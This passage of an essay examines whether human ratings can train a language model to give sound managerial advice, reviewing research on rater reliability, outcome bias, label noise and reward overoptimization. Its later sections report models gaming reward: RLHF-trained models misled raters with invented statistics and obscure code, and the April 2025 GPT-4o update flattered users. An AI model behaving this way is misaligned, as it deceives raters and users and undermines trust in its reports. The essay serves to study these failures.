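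Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who grouped occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Accountants, test pilots and livestock judges did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors did poorly. Personnel selection is the closest of these to general management, because judging people is a large part of a manager's job.

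### How far supervisors agree about the same person

Companies have rated their staff for decades, so there is far more data on judgements of employees than on judgements of strategy. Researchers usually measure agreement by the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 for overall job performance. According to Shen (2014), this estimate comes from 40 samples totalling 14,650 people.

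If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.52 means that two supervisors will agree on which of two randomly chosen employees is better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The contractors who rated answers to train InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, but supervisors who have worked with people for months don't seem to agree about them any more than the contractors agreed about chatbot answers.

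Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) argued in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* that 0.52 is too low, because earlier estimates included comparisons of a direct supervisor's ratings with those of, for example, a more senior leader. In the 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee, the average correlation was 0.65. It was 0.67 when people gave the ratings for research and 0.60 when the company used them in its ordinary operations.

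*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and also finds a reliability of 0.65. But the figure is 0.68 for ordinary jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones, so the newer research raises the estimate least for managers, the group that matters most here. On the same bell-curve assumption, two supervisors would agree on which of two managers is better about 69% of the time.

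*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of ratings, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The paper then estimated how much of the variation in the ratings came from each source.

| Source of the variation | First set | Second set |
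|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

Most of the small remainder came from the rater's position, for example as a boss or a subordinate.

The figure for the rater's tendencies includes anything that raises or lowers one person's ratings of a manager together without affecting anyone else's. The rater could be harsh or could like the manager personally. But the rater could also have seen something the others missed, which would be information rather than error.

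Later researchers have disputed this analysis. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all*, argued that unsuitable statistical models had hidden real differences between the ratings given by groups such as bosses and subordinates. Lance (2008) had already argued that researchers were wrong to treat such differences as bias. A manager's subordinates know how she behaves when a deadline slips, while her boss mostly knows whether she met it, so they have good reason to rate her differently.

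The finding that much of the variation in ratings comes from the rater has held up better than the view that all of this variation is error. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, a newer reanalysis of supervisors' ratings, attributes more than 49% of the variation to rater-related effects and more than 27% to general performance. The ratings' reliability depends on how much of the 49% reflects real differences of view rather than error, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

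RLHF avoids part of this problem by asking one rater to compare two answers. A rater's harshness applies equally to both, so it doesn't affect her choice. But if she likes bold plans, she will favour the bolder answer whether or not it is better. Averaging the judgements of several raters would reduce the effect of such personal tastes. If single supervisors' ratings of managers correlate at 0.57, the averages of two groups of four should correlate at 4 × 0.57 / (1 + 3 × 0.57), or about 0.84. However, all these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and averaging won't remove a shared bias, such as a tendency to overrate people who speak confidently.

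### Judging a decision by its result

Showing raters how each decision turned out may not improve their ratings, because people find it difficult to separate good judgement from good luck.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When the last eight students were asked whether the result should count, seven said it should not, even though it had affected their own ratings.

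The students may have suspected that a doctor knows more than a short description contains. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which nobody could know more than the odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The gamble's result therefore affected their ratings even when he hadn't taken it.

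In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, the better decision had the worse result. They asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and only one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

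These are small samples of students, not managers. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that outcomes again affected ratings when the medical experiment was repeated with 692 people recruited online. Baron and Hershey also cite a study in which managers included good outcomes among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions.

Those managers weren't necessarily making a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, because a bad result then makes it more likely that she ignored a warning. Results also help people learn the odds over a series of similar decisions. Marking a decision down for its result is a mistake when the judge already knows what the decision-maker knew and what the odds were.

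This complicates Christiano's idea of letting a rater see early results before she scores a decision. Suppose cutting the scope gave the warehouse software a 70% chance of being released by June, far higher than with any other option, but the project failed anyway. A rater who knows it failed will probably score the advice lower than it deserves. Good and bad luck would cancel out over thousands of similar projects, but a company may have only a dozen. It could ask raters to score the advice before they learn the result, and record the result separately. Asking them to ignore a result they already know is unlikely to be enough, since the students who thought results were irrelevant were still influenced by them.

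### Evidence that people can recognise good management

Good management has measurable effects, so it isn't just a matter of opinion. In a randomised trial at large Indian textile firms, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave some plants free consulting on management practices and compared them with a control group (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year and led the firms to open more plants within three years.

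The practices were fairly mundane, such as daily meetings about quality, formal monitoring and clearly defined responsibilities. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost the researchers $75,000 per plant. Firms whose plants got a diagnosis of their problems but no help fixing them typically didn't adopt the more complex practices.

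Nobody usually sees the results of the option not taken, but the trial's control plants showed roughly what would have happened without the consulting. The consultants recommended these practices before anyone had results from the trial, so they must have been able to recognise at least some good management in advance.

The firms' own owners and managers had not. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main reason was a lack of information, and that competition hadn't forced badly managed firms out of business. These people ran textile plants for a living, but if hired to rate advice, they might well have marked down a recommendation to hold daily quality meetings. A company that recruits raters only for their years in an industry could teach its model the industry's bad habits.

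Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. They report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap remained between them and the control plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

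Daily quality meetings are much easier to evaluate than the decision about the warehouse software, because many plants can try them and the drop in defects shows within months. The textile-plant trial therefore supports ratings of routine practice more than ratings of one-off choices. A competent rater could probably judge whether the model's advice makes one person responsible for each feature, or tells the head of operations to track the number of unfixed faults. But cancelling the project is a one-off choice, and no trial of textile plants can show whether she should do it.

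### Nine experts and their business proposals

Few studies have directly tested whether a language model can learn an expert's judgement of business ideas. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) did so with nine experts, and its results give reason for caution about trying to write such judgement down. Three of the experts were researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, with an average of eight years' experience. The other six worked in the IT industry and averaged 5.7 years. The experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and customer need.

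The researchers then tried to get a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each expert's scores. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Lin and colleagues write that experts can score the same proposal very differently, but they don't report how often any two of the nine agreed. The gap between 34% and 2% suggests that the experts used the scale in very different ways. It is weaker evidence that they preferred different proposals, because a model that ranked every proposal as an expert did but scored each one a point too high would match none of that expert's scores.

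The experts didn't always agree with themselves either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores were compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Their most interesting result is that adding experts' stated criteria to the model usually made its predictions less accurate. Each expert filled in a questionnaire about his or her background, criteria for each score, and reasons for scoring some example proposals. The researchers added this information through model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. Compared with using only the expert's background, adding the criteria reduced accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for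 one, and improved it by two percentage points for one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from about 32% to 18%. When the researchers also added the experts' reasons, accuracy was still lower for seven experts than with the background alone.

The experts may have relied on cues they couldn't put into words, like the nurses in the intensive care unit. Or they may have made up tidy reasons for their scores, since they filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring. The model may also have been too weak to apply the criteria. Lin and colleagues tested only one model and one editing method, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable, so the study can't show that stated criteria are useless in general.

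Examples helped more. When the researchers added a few proposals and the expert's scores for them to the model's instructions, accuracy rose for all nine experts, in one case from 23% to 44%. A company with a good judge of projects therefore has a reason to collect her decisions as well as her account of how she makes them.

How often the model matched the experts also depended on the criterion. With editing, it matched them 33% to 36% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, customer need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can judge the first three mostly from the text, while judging the other three requires outside knowledge or depends on values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because they say elsewhere that judging it often requires outside knowledge.

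The experts may also have known more about some questions than others. Someone with six years in IT has had many chances to learn which technical ideas work, but perhaps few to learn which products beat their competitors. Lin and colleagues measured whether the model gave the same score as the expert, not whether the expert was right, so a model that matched an expert perfectly could still be bad at predicting which business would succeed.

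## How far does the quality of feedback limit what a model can learn?

Raters' mistakes limit a model much less when they cancel out than when most raters share them. When raters share a mistake, more training on their ratings can make the model's advice worse.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Rater noise is the easier problem. Suppose raters compare two plans for a late project, and each rater accidentally picks the worse plan with probability e. If votes for the better plan count as +1 and votes for the worse one as −1, the average vote will be (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, which is 1 for perfect raters, 0.2 for raters who err 40% of the time, and zero for raters who guess at random. The random scatter in an average of n votes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a signal one-fifth as strong takes 25 times as many votes to detect equally reliably. In general, noise multiplies the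 data needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

A company can't observe the raters' error rate e, but it can observe how often two raters agree. If they err independently and at the same rate, they agree with probability A = 1 − 2e(1 − e), and the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² equals 1/(2A − 1). The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a factor of about 2.2. Two supervisors agree on which of two managers is better about 69% of the time, which gives about 2.6. If noise were the only problem, the company could solve it by buying two or three times as many ratings.

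It could also show each comparison to several raters and take the majority view. If 25 raters are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

Another 25 raters might also be right 60% of the time on average, but share a bias. On four-fifths of the comparisons, each of them is right 70% of the time. On the remaining fifth, the worse plan has impressive milestones with dates, and each rater is right only 20% of the time.

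| Raters per comparison | Majority right, noise only | Majority right, shared bias | Majority right on the biased fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% | 0.04% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Adding raters improves the second panel's overall accuracy but makes it almost certain to get the biased fifth of comparisons wrong. Checking how often the raters agree won't reveal the problem. Any two members of the first panel agree on 52% of comparisons, while any two members of the second agree on 60%, so the biased panel looks more reliable.

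The two kinds of error also affect a reward model differently. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of random errors. If 90% of careful raters would prefer plan A, and a random 20% of labels are reversed, A wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). The gap between the two plans' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but A still leads. In the biased fifth, however, 80% of raters prefer the worse plan, so the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 higher, and more data only reinforces the error.

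### Two attempts to teach summarising

Researchers at OpenAI met this problem when they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Raters picked the best of four summaries at a time, making up to 60,000 such choices for each task.

The models learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news articles. They liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text even better.

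Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model that copied, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, but the penalty for inaccuracy can't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters worked quickly by checking mainly for copying, which indicated that a summary was accurate. The researchers didn't notice the problem in time because new labels were used in training almost as soon as they arrived.

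The agreement figures in the paper's appendix provide a useful test for shared bias. On a different task, choosing the happiest of four story continuations, raters agreed with each other 38% of the time and researchers 62%, compared with 25% for random choices. If everyone either recognises the best answer or guesses, raters should agree with researchers about 47% of the time. They agreed 44% of the time, so the raters' errors on that task look like noise rather than a shared bias.

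On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, so the same calculation predicts 52% agreement between the two groups. The paper's appendix reports only 38%. The raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as you would expect if they shared a shortcut. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the figures have margins of error of about five points and the paper's main text gives the agreement between the two groups as 46% instead of 38%.

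A year later, much the same team tried again and put far more effort into the raters, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. Raters also had to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

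On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After an adjustment for length, raters preferred the summaries of the larger model (6.7 billion parameters) to human-written ones about 65% of the time. This is lower than the 96% of 2019 but more meaningful, because the raters now wanted roughly what the researchers wanted. The models had also changed. They were larger, and they started from a version that had already learned from human summaries, a step that had greatly reduced copying in the 2019 experiments too.

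Weak feedback can still be useful if its errors are random. Once the raters understood the task, their remaining errors behaved much like random noise. Taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help.

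A company could copy most of these methods for advice on late software projects, but it would need someone to set the standard for raters, as the researchers did. Stiennon and colleagues could read a post and judge whether a summary was good. Nobody can be as sure about a plan to cut a project's scope just from reading it, so training raters to agree with a senior manager may just spread her biases to all of them. The 2019 paper suggested asking raters to describe a problem with an answer or correct it. This may be more useful here, because people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that each has found a real one.

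### What bad labels do to recent models

Many researchers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to train a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, some of which they had reversed at random. Another AI model then judged it against a model trained on the original comparisons. Its win rate would have been 50% if the reversals had done no harm, but it was 45.9% with a tenth of the comparisons reversed, 41.7% with a fifth and 34.5% with three-tenths.

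Software can repair much of this damage. Two methods look for labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, then give them less weight or reverse them. Both kept the win rate at about 54% however many labels were wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models. They reversed labels in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, then had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers. GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default answer. With Llama 3.2, the pick won 80.0% of the time with the original labels, 78.3% with an extra 20% reversed and 69.7% with an extra 40% reversed. With a smaller Qwen 3 model, the figures were 63.4%, 55.5% and 43.9%, so with the most labels reversed, it would have been better to use the default answer than the reward model's pick.

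These experiments add noise, and there is much less evidence on shared bias. Luo and colleagues compared the two in simulations where they knew the true preferences. They reversed labels at random in one version and according to a feature unrelated to quality, like the dated milestones, in the other. They then measured the angle between the learned and true preferences. With correct labels, this error was about 0.15 in both versions. Random reversals increased it to 0.383 and feature-based reversals to 0.591, which the best of six correction methods reduced only to 0.566. The corrections hardly improved the angle for random reversals either, but more data should help in that case, because DPO can still learn the right direction when the errors are unrelated to the answers' features.

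Real ratings also contain errors that noise can't explain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that when people compared clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, their choices contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one set of comparisons and 55% in the other. Pure noise can't push the error rate above 50%, except by luck in a small sample. Either the raters preferred something associated with poor performance, or the programmed reward didn't capture what they were judging.

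Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied raters who answered inconsistently in two sets of human feedback. Leaving these raters out shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency were only noise, leaving them out should not have changed the average rating much.

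The share of wrong labels in ordinary preference datasets is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39% in HH-RLHF, which would multiply the data needed by about 20 if the errors were random. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with. A language model trained on the edited labels did better than one trained on the originals, so the edits probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But as *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out, preference data has no ground truth to check such corrections against. Some of the "wrong" labels may record a reasonable minority view. The paper that gives the 39% estimate also warns that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which could affect ratings of managerial advice.

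Tasks with checkable answers need good labels too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that training on purely random labels makes a model worse. Some earlier studies had reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but the paper traces such results to contaminated data.

### What happens when a model chases the score

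A reward model's mistakes do more harm when developers use it to search for the best answer. The simplest way to search is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

Suppose the quality of a model's advice follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A perfect judge who picks the best of 100 answers will gain about 2.5 points over an average answer. Now suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve, with three times the variance of quality. The scores then have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and a standard deviation of two points, so the winner scores about 5 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the fraction of this lead that reflects true quality equals the share of the scores'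 variance that comes from quality. Here that share is one quarter, so the true gain is about 1.25 points. A perfect judge could gain as much by picking the best of only six answers.

If the raters' errors are independent, averaging four raters cuts the error variance from 3 to 0.75 and increases the gain from 1.25 to about 1.9 points. Averaging doesn't increase the gain if all four raters share the same error.

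Even so, as long as very large errors are extremely rare, the company gains something from an imperfect judge, and it gains more if it searches through more answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than exponentially as x grows.

For example, suppose the judge overrates one answer in 1,000 by more than 10 points, one in a million by more than 100 and one in a billion by more than 1,000. Large differences in actual quality are much rarer, and only about one answer in 3.5 million is 5 points better than average. So an answer that scores 100 points above average is almost certainly an ordinary answer that the judge has badly overrated. As the company searches through more answers, the winner's expected quality falls toward that of an answer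 picked at random, until the whole gain is lost.

InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model averages β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model has moved. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could give its usual advice 99 times in 100 and otherwise give an answer that the judge overrates by more than 1,000 points. Its average score would rise by about 10 points or more for a KL divergence of only 0.15. With InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, the penalty would be only 0.003 points.

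This may not be a problem in current practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that they mostly looked light-tailed. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. However, they doubt that the errors are independent, and they expect some future rewards could have heavy tails. A company can guard against the extreme case by capping the score.

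What researchers have actually observed lies between steady improvement and a total loss. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model chases a reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed these curves:

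Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in quality over the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the method, the reward model and its data. In both curves, quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would make the chosen answer worse.

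Independent, bell-shaped errors can't cause this fall, because with such errors true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If the more detailed plan usually won those comparisons, a reward model may learn that more detail is always better, and a language model trained to maximize its score will eventually write a 60-page plan for a two-week delay. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they were less prone to this problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, which would be a serious obstacle in a narrow domain with few specialists.

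The stand-in for the human was perfectly consistent, and its biases counted as the truth. The curves therefore show only the damage from a reward model's failure to copy its teacher, not the damage from a teacher who is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern with real raters. Light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but after heavy training the raters tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model predicted they would like. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality.

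In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) connect the peak to the amount of feedback. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. A developer should therefore let the model drift further only as log M grows. They tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains closely, though log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. The pattern held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

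If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. In the best-of-100 example, raising the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality from 0.5 to 0.7 would give the company the same improvement. The two calculations rest on different simplifications, but they suggest that a company with a few hundred comparisons from specialists should try to improve its specialists' judgement before paying for 500 times as many ratings.

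## Does training on ratings improve the work, or only how it looks?

A model can earn higher ratings by learning what raters like, without improving its work. To test whether the work has improved, researchers need tasks for which they know the right answer but raters have trouble finding it. That rules out managerial decisions, so the most direct experiment used reading comprehension and programming.

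### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train small language models on these two tasks and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of several thousand words, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

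The raters were fairly well qualified. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They had dropped 20 other people after a practice round for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

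The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

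Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases, but the raters' verdicts did.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

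The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

The raters' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and included invented statistics and selective quotations that raters found convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the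 full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, and raters often said they were unsure. So raters can miss a real improvement, as well as approve of work that only looks better.

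### Does the experiment resemble real training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they later found in the experiment's code. The language model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score only whether an argument sounded right. When the researchers reran the training, the language model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

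They then repeated the training with the general reward model under more realistic conditions, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the models having the full passage.

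This is strong evidence that RLHF doesn't have to produce the pattern Wen and colleagues found. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study. The retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how often raters would have accepted those answers. The critique also casts less doubt on the programming result than on the reading results. The code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the solutions' length, which may have encouraged dense programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

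In that version, the original researchers reply that many companies also have to shorten their training texts. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check long documents.

The critics are right that a competent developer would let both models read the story. But for managerial advice, the version where they couldn't read it may be closer to real life. A rater usually sees only the advice about the late warehouse software, and if the head of operations described the problem in a paragraph, the model may know little more. Neither can then tell which advice is right, so training can only teach the model to sound right. The head of operations could reduce this problem by giving the project files to the model, the raters and the reward model.

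### Confidence, length and agreement

Raters with little time or information have to rely on what they can see, such as how confident an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by secretly instructing language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

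The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive answers sounded and their overall ratings. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that raters were rewarding confidence itself. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. They call this evidence preliminary, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in more than its use of human feedback.

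In another part of the study, one group rated answers overall while another group marked ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although a manager would usually prefer no figure to a wrong one.

Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others, in which a reward model learned from votes on a question-and-answer website. A language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality. A developer who reads a few of those answers will probably notice the problem, but excessive agreement with the reader is harder to notice.

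This last fault is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. They often abandoned a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

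To see whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

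A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that helped to train Claude 2 gave a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

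These raters didn't hold the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. They chose the wrong answer because it was persuasive, not because it flattered them. A user who rates an answer to her own question can be misled by both persuasion and flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered the danger of training on users' ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

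OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

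The same weakness affected the tests before release. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automatic tests also looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

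A company that trains a model to advise its managers could easily improve only how the advice looks. If the head of operations gives advice a thumbs-up on the day she reads it, she doesn't yet know how the project will turn out, so she is rating how the advice makes her feel about it. A specialist who rates the advice without knowing which option she favours is less likely to reward the model for agreeing with her.

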